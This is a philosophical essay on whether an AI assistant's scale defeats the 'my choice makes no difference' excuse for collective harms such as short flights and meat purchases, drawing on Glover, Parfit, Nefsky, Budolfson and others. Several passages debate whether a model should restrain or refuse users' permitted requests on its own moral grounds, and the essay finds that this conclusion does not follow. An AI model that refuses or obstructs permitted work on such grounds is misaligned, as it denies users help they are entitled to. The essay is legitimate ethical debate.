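# Does an AI model's total effect defeat the excuse that one user's choice makes no difference?

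## The excuse that one choice makes no difference, and the argument against it

The inefficacy excuse is the claim that an act is not wrong because the collective harm would be just as bad without it. Collective harm is harm that many similar acts produce together, although none of them seems to make a difference alone. A person who asks an AI assistant to book a short flight and says the plane will fly anyway is making this excuse. Climate change is the usual example of collective harm. Julia Nefsky's *The Problem of Collective Impact* adds factory farming, where a large fall in demand would spare many animals but no farm changes its plans over one purchase. In such cases, each person can ask what the point of holding back would be.

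Philosophers have argued about the excuse since at least the 1970s, mostly as it applies to individuals such as a driver, a shopper or a voter. An AI assistant is in a different position, because one model may answer the same kind of request millions of times. A plane may well fly whether or not one user is aboard, but an assistant that helps everybody book short flights might shift demand enough for an airline to notice. The assistant may then be unable to use the same excuse. Whether that would give it a reason to hold its users back is a separate and harder question.

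### Beans, switches and a Sunday drive

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* in 1975; Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, is the same essay in Polish. In one case, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts about doing this again. Each plate holds 100 beans, and the pleasure of eating one bean is too small to notice, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The bandits leave with 100 beans each and clear consciences, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover responds with a "principle of divisibility". When harm comes in degrees and a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm, not zero.

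Glover applied the principle only to harms that come in degrees. His example is a heater left on during a power shortage, which might lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. He treated elections differently, because a vote either changes the result or has no effect on it. A short flight involves both kinds of effect. Warming rises by degrees with the fuel burned, but whether the airline runs the plane at all is a yes-or-no decision. The user is thinking of that decision when saying that the plane will fly anyway, so the bean example alone does not settle the user's case.

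Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave an example involving pain instead of lunch. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim could notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers reorganise so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as ever, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought that each of these Harmless Torturers acts just as wrongly as he did before. We could acquit them only if we assumed that only the effects of each particular act count. Parfit rejected that assumption and argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

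Parfit was less sure about a tiny act that isn't part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Suppose only one torturer turns up for work, the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and he presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but knew many people who disagreed. Glover imagined the only person in a country to ignore an appeal to save electricity. He leaned towards thinking that if the small effects never add up to anything noticeable, there is no harm to divide. Both men condemn the act when the small effects do add up, as they do with flying.

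Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) defends the excuse in *It's Not My Fault*. He examined moral principles that might condemn driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun on a Sunday afternoon and found none he could defend. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, quotes his central claim that the drive is "neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming". Warming will happen without the drive, and the drive alone would not cause any. A University of Colorado course handout, *Against Individual Responsibility*, includes an estimate that burning a gallon of fuel is like adding one drop to a flood a metre deep and 18.2 square kilometres in area.

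Sinnott-Armstrong, as the University of Colorado handout presents his view, uses intention to explain why the torturers are guilty and the driver is innocent. If five people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, when three could have done it, all five mean to kill. In a noisy airport, where the din makes some passengers miss an announcement and then their flights, a person who speaks to a friend means no harm and does no wrong. The user with the short flight looks more like the talker than the killer. But the airport is a gentle example, as the handout's own comments make clear, because missing a flight is a mild harm. The talkers also may not know that they are causing it, whereas someone who says the plane will fly anyway has evidently heard the objection to flying.

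Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the view again, this time explicitly for "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas. Nor did Sinnott-Armstrong ever let everybody off. He put the duty to act on governments, since some countries emit so much that they would probably cause some warming by themselves, and he advised the driver to work for better laws. Freiman objects that political action is usually just as futile. One vote has roughly a one in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and a protest would go just as well with one marcher fewer. If futility excuses the drive, then it excuses staying at home on polling day. (Freiman takes no position on whether it excuses either.)

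Sinnott-Armstrong's excuse covers an actor whose contribution is too small to noticeably change the total, but not an actor large enough to do so. An AI assistant with millions of users falls somewhere between the driver and the government in size, and nobody designed the excuse for that case.

### Four parties and three terms

At least four parties are involved when an AI model answers a user's question about a trip that causes emissions, and the excuse may hold for one and fail for another. The user chooses the trip, pays for it and enjoys it. The model is the trained system that produces the answer for everyone who asks. The developer trains the model and decides, in broad terms, how it should respond. The people harmed are mostly outside the conversation, and for a flight they include people not yet born. They never agreed to the harm, and like the villagers they lose the same amount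 however finely the others divide the responsibility.

Their loss is an externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on people who take no part in it. The traveller gets the trip and the airline gets the fare, while third parties bear some of the damage. Even when the total externality is real, it can be unclear what any one buyer adds to it.

The excuse depends only on the marginal effect, which is the change in harm that one more or one fewer act causes, given what everyone else does. People often confuse this with an average. The University of Colorado handout cites John Nolt's 2011 calculation that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of two future people. A figure like that comes from dividing a total among contributors, and the handout's reply is that such a share doesn't show that one person's restraint would save anybody. Mark Budolfson,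 who defends the idea that nobody has to do what is both burdensome and futile, also insists on distinguishing average from marginal effects.

A model's footprint is all the demand that passes through it, whether or not the model could change that demand. Its net effect is the part that would disappear without it. If an assistant books 10,000 short-haul seats a week, its footprint is 10,000 seats. If it stopped and 9,000 of those travellers booked on the airline's website instead, its net effect would be at most 1,000 seats. Headlines about the scale of AI use give very little information about net effect.

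### The argument in six steps

With those terms in place, the case against the assistant's use of the excuse goes as follows.

1. The inefficacy excuse covers any act that makes no difference to a collective harm.
2. One user's request makes no difference.
3. The model's answers to all such requests, taken together, do make a difference.
4. Those answers are one policy of one agent, a policy being one way of responding that a model applies to every request of a kind.
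5. So the model lacks the excuse.
6. So the model should restrain each user.

Restraint here means anything a model does to reduce a kind of user conduct, from a suggestion to a refusal.

One request can do nothing even though all requests together do a lot. Parfit describes a rescue in which four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred miners, and five people stand on it. If any one of the five left, all the miners would still live, so each person's marginal effect is zero, but if all five left, the miners would die. When a single policy governs a set of acts, the block effect is the change that comes from altering the whole set at once. The argument against the excuse depends on the model having a block effect even though each user's marginal effect is negligible.

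The opening premise oversimplifies what defenders of the excuse believe. In Budolfson's version, which Freiman quotes, a person escapes a requirement only if meeting it would burden them and would not significantly improve anyone's welfare, and no significant duty of another kind supports it. Fairness might be such a duty, so a user could make no difference and still lack an excuse. The argument would then need repair before the model comes into it.

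The argument against the excuse depends mainly on treating a model's many answers as one policy. People have long met the excuse with the question "What if everyone did that?", which has never worked very well on individuals. If everyone played baseball instead of farming we would starve, yet nobody does wrong by playing baseball. Glover drew on David Lyons's argument that once an act is properly described, including what other people are really doing, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what happens if I do. For one traveller, everyone else's choice of flight is hypothetical or out of their control, but the same model really does answer all the travellers, so "What if it did this every time?" is a question about its actual behaviour.

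The assistant resembles a torturer of the Bad Old Days, who cannot excuse each turn separately because he makes all thousand. Its users are more like the Harmless Torturers, each of whom adds one turn to the total. But the old torturer worked every switch himself, while the assistant carries out what a different person decides each time. Whether its answers count as one agent's conduct is open to dispute, though Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its model's decisions as resembling policies.

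A model that lost this excuse would still have another. Glover separates "one person changes nothing" from "if I don't do it, someone else will", the excuse of a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research because another candidate would otherwise take it. A very large assistant may lose the first excuse but keep the second, if the travellers it turns away book through a rival. Leakage is the share of restrained requests that users carry out by another route. If leakage is high enough, a model with an enormous footprint has almost no effect on how many planes fly.

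Step 6 does not follow even if everything up to step 5 is right. The model can lack an excuse without being in the wrong, because the flights also do people good and that good may justify the help. The argument also grants that the individual user's request makes no difference and is therefore excused, yet it concludes that the model should restrain that same user. This conclusion needs a further premise, something like the claim that a model with a reason to reduce a total harm may do so by restraining each person who contributes, including people whose own contribution is excused. The size of the total does not establish that premise, which concerns what may be asked of each user.

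Two examples in the University of Colorado handout show why the premise needs its own defence. If a government neglects a bridge, an ordinary citizen does not acquire a duty to mend it, but if the government closes the schools, a parent probably does acquire a duty to teach their own children. So a group's duty only sometimes passes to its members. The assistant's case is slightly different, because the question is whether the model's reason allows it to limit the user, but the step from the whole to the individual is just as doubtful.

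Nefsky gives a different reason for caution. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one particular drive need not be wrong, but thinks people still have an "imperfect" obligation, a term she borrows from Kant. They should refrain from flying and driving enough of the time, but need not do so at every opportunity. If she is right, the assistant can learn almost nothing from one booking request about whether this user is falling short, because the user may have taken the train on the last five trips.

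The following sections test the premises in a slightly different order from the argument's. *Check whether one user's excuse holds* covers steps 1 and 2, on the single user, and the expected-effect reply that a tiny chance of causing a large harm still counts. *Decide whose act the model's answers are* covers step 4, the claim that many answers make up one agent's policy. *Estimate what the model can change* tests step 3, an empirical claim, against rival assistants and slack in supply chains. *Compare the total harm with the total benefit* examines the move from step 5 to step 6, since a model needs no excuse for help that does more good than harm. *Decide what can fairly be asked of one user* discusses the premise missing before step 6. The word "restrain" in step 6 covers very different measures, and *Choose between informing, defaults and refusal* discusses which to use. *What the argument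 establishes* returns to step 6 as a whole, for a given kind of request.

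## Check whether one user's excuse holds

Step 2 of the argument grants that one user's request makes no difference. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think this concedes far too much. In their view, the user wrongly assumes that if an act will probably do nothing, its effects are not worth counting. They consider an act's expected effect, which is the sum of the sizes of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability.

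### A small chance of a large effect

Imagine a supplier of chicken meals that cuts its orders only in lots of 10,000. Small falls in sales change nothing, but once sales have dropped by 10,000 the supplier cancels 10,000 meals. A user who asks an assistant to order one of these meals knows roughly how the supplier works, but has no idea how close sales are to the next cut. Of every 10,000 buyers who might drop out, one brings sales down to the trigger, and for all the user knows it could be any of them. Not buying therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing 10,000 meals and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of removing none:

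(1/10,000 × 10,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 1 meal

That equals the average effect, which is the number of meals cancelled divided by the number of people who stopped buying. The lot size doesn't change the result. If the supplier cut orders by 50,000 at a time, the chance would be a fifth as large and the effect five times as large.

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each made this argument about factory-farmed chicken. Budolfson (2018) quotes all three at length in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* before attacking their argument. Singer held that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds is worth as much as the certainty of saving ten. Norcross supposed that Americans eat 25 chickens a year each and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give them up. One person who gives up chicken then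 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected number spared is 25, the same number that person would have eaten. Singer and Norcross both admitted that they had no idea what the real numbers were, but they didn't think they needed to know, since any threshold gives the same answer.

Longer supply chains do not change the result by themselves. McMullen and Halteman (2018) point out in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that each extra layer only adds more probabilities and effect sizes to multiply. If a shop orders chickens in tens and its wholesaler orders in thousands, buying one chicken has a 1 in 10 chance of changing the shop's order, which has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the wholesaler's. The buyer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting 1,000 chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

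Allan Gibbard had given a more general argument in 1971, about people who cheat on their gas use and so strain the supply. Write H(k) for the harm when k people cheat. The harm that n cheats do together is the sum of the steps from one number to the next:

[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n−1)] = H(n) − H(0)

If the total on the right is large, the steps on the left can't all be zero, so some people make a difference. The average step is the total divided by n, but it doesn't follow that a given person's step is average, which is the starting point of Budolfson's objection.

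### When the trigger is known to be far away

Suppose the buyer of the chicken meal learns that sales would have to fall by another 4,000 before the supplier cut anything, and that sales hardly ever change by that much. The lots are still 10,000 meals and the average effect is still one meal, but this buyer's expected effect is close to zero.

Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints cheap paper T-shirts in his basement. For years he has printed 20,000 a month, sold between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sold the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If customers buy more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next one. By the reasoning about chickens, each purchase would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, which averages to one extra shirt per purchase. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that this is wrong, because the chance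 that a given purchase is number 18,001 is far smaller than 1 in 5,000.

Budolfson accepts that a person who knew only the average might reasonably use it as an estimate, but he objects that people usually know more. He compares a supply chain to an election in which one candidate has a reliable lead. A single vote is then much less likely to decide the result than it would be in a close race with the same number of voters, and deciding the result wouldn't have a larger effect to make up for the smaller chance.

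How much this lowers the expected effect depends on how predictable other people are. Suppose the other buyers' purchases follow a bell curve around their present level, with one trigger 4,000 purchases below that level and another 6,000 above it. The "spread" is the standard deviation, so purchases fall within one spread of the present level about two times in three.

| Spread in other people's purchases | Expected effect of one purchase |
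|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 meals |
| 2,000 | 0.29 meals |
| 3,000 | 0.73 meals |
| 4,000 | 0.93 meals |

If sales are very steady, Budolfson is right and the buyer's effect almost vanishes. But if sales can easily vary by 4,000, knowing that the trigger is 4,000 away makes hardly any difference, and the buyer's expected effect is again nearly one meal. Knowing where the trigger is can also weaken the excuse. If expected sales are right at a trigger and the spread is 1,000, one purchase has an expected effect of about four meals. Gibbard's sum must still hold, so if most buyers have a smaller effect than the average, some must have a larger one.

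In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, finds Budolfson's argument interesting in theory but doubts that it often applies in practice. The argument requires consumption to be stable or easy to predict. But people who are thinking about giving up meat for moral reasons have cause to wonder how many others are thinking the same, so they can't be confident that the trigger will stay far away. Chappell allows that reasonable people can disagree about this.

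### Buffers in real supply chains

A buffer is slack in a supply chain, such as stock or waste, that absorbs small changes in demand. Everyone in this debate agrees that buffers exist. Meat goes out of date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf, and the seller passes it on for dog food or has it rendered into animal feed. Budolfson thinks the size of these buffers matters less than their reliability. He argues that as long as every stage is sure to have some slack, the effect of one purchase will almost certainly disappear before it reaches the farm.

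McMullen and Halteman reply that a buyer who knows there is a buffer still doesn't know where in it she stands. Richard's customers know his sales, his print run and how many sales would change it, but supermarket customers have nothing like that information. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism*, describes a shop that sells about 100 sirloin steaks on a normal day and stocks 110, which gives it a reliable buffer of ten. But the shop chose 110 because it expected to sell 100, so at some point falling sales will lead it to stock fewer, and a bigger reserve would only change where that point is.

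The two examples differ in whether the stock follows demand. Richard prints 20,000 shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000, so his buffer absorbs small changes. The supermarket adjusts its order to its sales and keeps a margin on top. A buffer like the supermarket's gives the customer no reason to think that her effect is below average, and most of the food trade seems more like the supermarket than like Richard. McMullen and Halteman argue that orders should follow sales where producers compete hard, because a firm that kept ordering meat it couldn't sell at a good price would lose money. They concede Budolfson's logical point that a marginal effect need not equal the average.

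Budolfson also cites evidence that ranchers who own their land decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their finances, their grazing and the cost of feed. He thinks small changes in the feedlot price of cattle matter least. When conditions worsen, many ranchers feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to hold as many cattle as their permits allow. In poultry, he says, demand is fairly insensitive to price, and profits depend mostly on the cost of feed and fuel.

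This evidence may not show what Budolfson wants it to show. If a rancher fills the permit whatever the price of beef, one buyer has no effect on that herd, but neither would a moderately large group of buyers. That lowers the average effect as well as the marginal one. The evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that demand controls production at all, which would weaken step 3 of the argument along with step 2. To give the single user an excuse that the group lacks, the evidence would have to show that a single purchase does less than its share of the whole group's effect.

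Budolfson bases his case on a description of how the trade works, and does not measure how close any shop or farm is to changing its order. According to an abstract for *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016), a short chapter that reviews the evidence, one person's purchases probably make no direct difference. A defender of the expected-effect reply could agree, since the buyer of the chicken meal has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference but still has an expected effect of one meal.

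Buffers also vary a lot between products. Electricity may be the best case for the excuse. Budolfson says that turning off the lights in one home only lowers the voltage nearby by an amount no power station could detect, and that the change on the meter is lost to rounding when the company adds up its readings. Petrol is closer to the worst case. In a footnote to a different paper, *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson says that the petrol supply chain has much less of a buffer than the one for animal products. So even the excuse's main defender does not claim that it works equally well for every product.

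For the user who wants a short flight, the buffer is the empty seats. The user is nearly always right that tomorrow's plane will fly anyway, but bookings can influence how many flights the airline schedules next season. The airline has an exact record of every seat it sold, but the user can't see it. The claim that this booking is far from any trigger is therefore a guess, which does not justify estimating the booking's effect at much below the average.

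### The harm from one person's emissions

If a booking has some effect on how much fuel airlines burn, we still need to know what a little extra fuel does. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher who helped write the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, uses the term "individual denialists" for philosophers who think that one person's emissions do no harm. He thinks each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

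Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises his estimate of how much an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives. The total is six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and about half a year if the response is moderately strong. He calls the estimate very tentative, and it covers only the shortening of lives. The higher figure is a real possibility, since Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, says that emissions are still rising and that the world is on track for about three degrees of warming by the end of the century.

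In a separate study, Daniel Bressler of Columbia University estimated one extra death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added to the 2020 rate of emissions, according to IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person*. That is about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans. Mother Jones' *Here's Some Depressing Math* (2021) reported Bressler's warning that the death estimate may be far too low, because it includes deaths from heat but not from floods, storms or failed harvests.

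Bressler's numbers imply that an American emits about 1,270 tonnes over a lifetime. If Broome's average American emits that much, and a seat on a short flight accounts for a tenth of a tonne, the seat takes roughly 20 minutes to four and a half hours of life from other people in total. On Bressler's figure, it causes about one 44,000th of a death. Both harms are small, but a traveller might reconsider a flight that saves two hours if it takes four from other people.

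Scaling down like this treats one seat's harm as proportional to its fuel, which individual denialists reject. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, by Nefsky, discusses an unpublished paper in which Budolfson argues that one trip can't trigger any climate threshold. Billions of other people are emitting all the time, so without the trip the atmosphere would have reached the threshold an imperceptible moment later. Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, and that even a tiny shift in timing could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky doesn't accept this, and she seems to be right. A random disturbance is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two chances cancel out.

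A better reply to Budolfson is that a tiny delay for everyone still matters. If the world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, emitting a tenth of a tonne less delays each threshold by around 80 millionths of a second. Across eight billion people, that adds up to about a week of human life lived before the threshold instead of after it. If life after the threshold is slightly worse, the harm of emitting that tenth of a tonne is part of the value of that week. In *The focus on emissions*, Broome (2023) makes the related point that the date at which the world reaches a given temperature matters morally.

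Nefsky describes one more way a drive could matter. Global emissions might peak exactly as the world crosses a threshold, in which case the world would never have crossed it without that last drive. She calls this highly unlikely and concludes that the chance of making a difference is real but extremely small. But any one buyer is also unlikely to hit the supplier's trigger. The importance of either coincidence depends on its probability multiplied by the harm, and crossing a threshold that the world would otherwise never have crossed could cause harm for centuries. Broome holds that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity. If so, an extra tonne does roughly the average harm per tonne, whichever thresholds it affects.

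Nobody knows how close the climate is to its next threshold the way Richard's customers know how close he is to printing more shirts, so the excuse looks weaker for emissions than for electricity or beef. But *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, a reply in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, objects that Broome's argument condemns acts it shouldn't and conflicts with his own defence of carbon offsetting.

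### Nefsky's dilemma

Nefsky's main objection to the expected-effect approach is also that it makes either too many acts wrong or none. She compares two imaginary people. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, and on most Sundays drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and mostly walks, cycles or takes public transport. She occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike.

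Suppose one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips to the woods burn the same amount of fuel and give the same pleasure. Their expected effects are identical, so anyone who judges each act by its expected effect has to give both the same verdict. If the chance of harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday of her life. If it is large enough, Green does wrong by going hiking. Nefsky finds both results unbelievable.

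A defender might say that Green enjoys her trips more because they are rare. Nefsky answers that this needn't be true, since Lavish may have come to love the familiar route, and that Green shouldn't need a special thrill to justify a hike anyway. Another defence is to judge whole patterns of behaviour, since many small risks add up to a large one. But on the standard theory, the verdict on a pattern must agree with the verdicts on its acts. If Lavish's year of Sunday drives is wrong, then at least some of those drives are wrong, and so is a matching drive by Green.

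People who already accept the standard theory can say that Green's drive is slightly wrong, and Nefsky admits that her argument won't persuade them. Her argument also concerns whether the drive is wrong, not whether it has any effect. She says Green may have a climate-related reason not to drive, even though driving is permissible. That is enough to undermine the user's claim that there is no point in holding back. The person booking a short flight could be in Green's position, with a small reason against the trip and no duty to cancel it.

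Nefsky's own solution is an imperfect obligation to hold back enough of the time, which she also applies to coffee. If one cup has almost no chance of affecting a farmer, buying an ordinary coffee now and then is fine, but a daily habit is not. She is less sure about factory-farmed meat, where many people feel that every purchase is wrong. She suspects that buying a chicken just feels more consequential than driving a car, and that the feeling would fade if people took in how unlikely one purchase is to matter. That depends on how large the chance is, which Budolfson and his critics disagree about. Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, similarly proposes that veganism is morally good but not necessarily obligatory.

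### Differences too small to notice

A different problem arises when an act certainly has an effect, but one too small to feel. In Parfit's Drops of Water, ten thousand men lie in the desert in agonising thirst. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, and the driver will share the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which he won't notice. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses this case and Parfit's torturers to argue that the usual replies to the excuse are incomplete.

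The expected-effect reply seems to work for the pint of water. Ten thousand drops make a pint, so if every drop counts for a little, giving ten thousand thirsty men a drop each does about as much good as giving one of them a pint. Nefsky questions whether a drop counts at all. In the torturers case, too, no single turn of the dial seems to add any pain. Gibbard's sum would then fail, because the effects of the single turns would add up to zero even though the victims end up in agony.

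Kagan and others think this is impossible. If every step added nothing, the total would be nothing, so the pain must change at some step, whether or not the victim can report which. Nefsky isn't convinced that there must be a definite step where it changes. The dispute is partly about vague boundaries, such as how many grains make a heap, and is unlikely to be settled soon. Many requests to an assistant don't involve this problem. Meals, seats and flights come in whole numbers, so there is always a fact about whether one more purchase led to one more order. Vagueness can arise only about how much a little extra warming or hunger hurts somebody.

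Nefsky's other worry applies even if each turn of the dial makes a small but real difference. Suppose there is only one victim and each torturer gets a back massage for turning the dial. The tiny extra pain might matter less than the massage, and then every torturer's act would be justified by its expected effects. Chappell answers that a tiny pain lasting for decades could easily outweigh a massage, and that harm to someone in a terrible state may deserve extra weight. If each massage really does outweigh the pain added by one turn, then a thousand massages outweigh all the pain, and the whole arrangement is justified by its expected effects as well as each turn. Some people will find that monstrous, but they are objecting to one person suffering agony so that many others can have small pleasures, which is a separate issue from whether one act makes a difference.

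Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, claims that every argument for the excuse rests on at least one of five mistakes.

- **Rounding to zero** means treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.
- The **chunky** fallacy is to say that a system ignores small changes although it responds to large ones, when enough small changes make a large one.
- The **first-increment** fallacy takes the first step in a series as typical of the rest. Chappell finds it in Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about greenhouse gases.
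- **Verbal vagueness** confuses a vague word with a vague world. "Looks red" has blurred edges, but the light reaching the eye changes by precise amounts.
- The **fluctuation** fallacy infers from the role of luck that there is no definite tipping point. How many fish a fleet can take before the stock collapses may depend on the weather, but some number still tips it.

Chappell asked readers for an argument that avoids all five mistakes on his list, and the T-shirt example seems to be one. Budolfson doesn't round the chance down to zero. He says only that it is far below 1 in 5,000, and he agrees that Richard's printing responds to large changes and has an exact tipping point. His claim is about where the customer stands in relation to that point. The list works well, though, against someone who says only that the plane will fly anyway. That person is rounding to zero, and is probably also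 assuming that an airline that wouldn't notice one missing passenger wouldn't notice a thousand.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks the debate sets too high a standard for the individual act. On her view, an act can help to bring about a result that would have happened without it. A vote for a candidate who wins by a million votes is still part of what elected that candidate. Asker (2023), a critic of the view, states its two conditions. When the person acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people act this way, and possible that it will happen partly because enough of them do.

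Asker illustrates the conditions with a sinking ship. The passengers are bailing water with buckets, and enough bailing would save the ship. But the ship also has infallible pumps that will start just in time if the passengers fail. If the bailing succeeds, each bucket may be part of the cause, but it doesn't help in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, the ship could either sink or be saved, and every bucket would help, even if no single bucket determined which happened.

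If Nefsky is right, the excuse fails even in some cases where the expected effect is almost nothing. A person who gives up short flights makes progress towards less warming while the amount of warming is not yet settled, however small the chance that one trip changes it. But Richard's customers would still have the excuse if his sales had no real prospect of reaching 18,001.

This approach's two conditions are either met or not met, so they can show that a person has a reason but not how strong that reason is. Someone choosing between a cheap flight and a long train journey needs to know both. Asker argues that the account fails the standards Nefsky set for her rivals, including the demand that a reason be strong enough not to lose to minor gains in pleasure or convenience. Nefsky's own answer is that the duty becomes an imperfect one when an act is very unlikely to make a difference.

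The same gap affects Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the set. Parfit had offered further principles for deciding which acts belong, but later admitted that they excluded the acts he wanted to condemn. Budolfson sees a similar problem with the objection that buying from a cruel producer supports cruelty. He argues that if one purchase doesn't change how many animals the farm raises, it doesn't change the farm's profits either. So where the excuse holds, it also weakens the charge of complicity.

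### Which requests keep the excuse

The excuse that one user's choice makes no difference fails when the expected effect of one request is about equal to the average effect of all requests like it. This is probably true of ordering a chicken meal from a shop that restocks according to sales and, on Broome's view, of burning a tonne of carbon. Each user already has a reason to hold back that is proportionate to the harm. An assistant that handles ten million such orders faces ten million of these small reasons, but its scale doesn't create them and isn't needed to defeat any user's excuse. With or without an assistant, whether the reason is strong enough to matter depends on what the user gains.

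When one request's effect is well below the average, the model's scale may matter. The clearest cases are those like Richard's shirts, where demand is steady, output is fixed and the trigger is known to be a long way off. One user's excuse is then nearly sound, but a large enough group of users could push sales past the trigger. How far an assistant's users form such a group, and whether they would buy the same thing elsewhere anyway, are separate questions.

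Some requests belong in neither class because the average effect of a request is close to zero. If a rancher's permit fixes the size of the herd, or if demand for a product barely affects how much of it anyone makes, even millions of requests together have very little effect. The number of requests an assistant handles in such a market is therefore no evidence against the assistant or its users.

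Usually nobody in the conversation knows where the trigger lies, so the average is the sensible starting estimate. Someone who wants to use a much lower one should have specific evidence, such as a fixed timetable or a long record of steady sales, and not just the fact that supply chains contain waste. A shop's own assistant with access to the stock records might know that today's order is already fixed and that sales are nowhere near changing the next one, but a general-purpose assistant usually knows no more than the user does.

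## Decide whose act the model's answers are

Adding up all the requests a model handles only matters if somebody is answerable for the total. A million strangers who each take one short flight also have a large combined effect, and nobody thinks this alone defeats the excuse for any of them. Step 4 of the argument is that a model's answers are different because they are one policy of one agent. The part about one policy is mostly right, but the part about one agent is harder to defend, because the agent could be the single conversation, the model or the company that trained it, and the users make many of the decisions themselves.

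### Why copies of a model answer alike

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Training adjusts the weights and then stops. The company that runs the model copies the finished weights onto many machines, so users in Lisbon and Oslo may be talking to different machines that do the same arithmetic.

A model uses the text of a conversation so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually picks among them partly at random. Two people who type the same request can therefore get different answers, but the probabilities are the same for both, and over many conversations the random differences average out. Suppose a model suggests flying for 70 per cent of the weekend trips it plans. Nobody can predict what it will suggest for one trip, but over a million trips it will suggest flying about 700,000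 times, and chance will rarely change that figure by more than a thousand.

A million human travel agents might produce an equally steady total, but anyone who wanted to change it would have to persuade them one at a time. A developer can change 100,000 plans at once by retraining its model so that the 70 per cent becomes 60.

The copies behave differently in different places because businesses that build products on a model add their own instructions, and some products keep notes about each user. A budget airline's assistant and a railway's assistant could run on the same weights and give opposite recommendations. The policy is the whole pattern of which answer the model gives in which situation.

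Copies answer alike because they share the same training, but what happens in one conversation has no effect on the others. If the Lisbon copy talks somebody out of a flight, the weights don't change, so the Oslo copy responds just as it would have anyway. Philosophers disagree about how much this lack of influence matters. If you and an exact duplicate of yourself faced the same choice in separate rooms, causal decision theorists would say you should consider only what your own choice brings about. Evidential decision theorists would say you should also consider what your choice tells you about the duplicate's, since the duplicate will almost certainly choose the same. On the evidential view, a copy that is asked for one flight may have to reason as if it were deciding about all of them. On the causal view, one copy's answer affects one booking, and only whoever sets the weights affects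 them all.

### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic already wants Claude to think of its responses as policies. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains its models towards. It says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs and intentions send Claude messages. Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looking for the best way to respond to all of them.

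The example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 senders may want to hurt somebody, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the help to do harm. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the other senders benefit a lot.

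In all these cases the senders differ and Claude can't tell them apart, so the thousand people represent the probability that any one sender is dangerous. Suppose 999 of them each gain one unit of benefit from an answer and the last uses it to do X units of harm that he couldn't have done otherwise. Answering is the better policy if X is less than 999. If only one sender in a million is dangerous, answering is still better when X is nearly a million. The exercise is useful because someone looking at a single friendly message could easily forget the rare dangerous sender.

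Requests for short flights are different, because all 1,000 senders add a little harm. If each traveller gains g and adds harm h, a policy of booking the flights does 1,000 × g of good and 1,000 × h of harm. The number of travellers cancels out, so the policy does more good than harm when g is greater than h, which is also the test for a single traveller.

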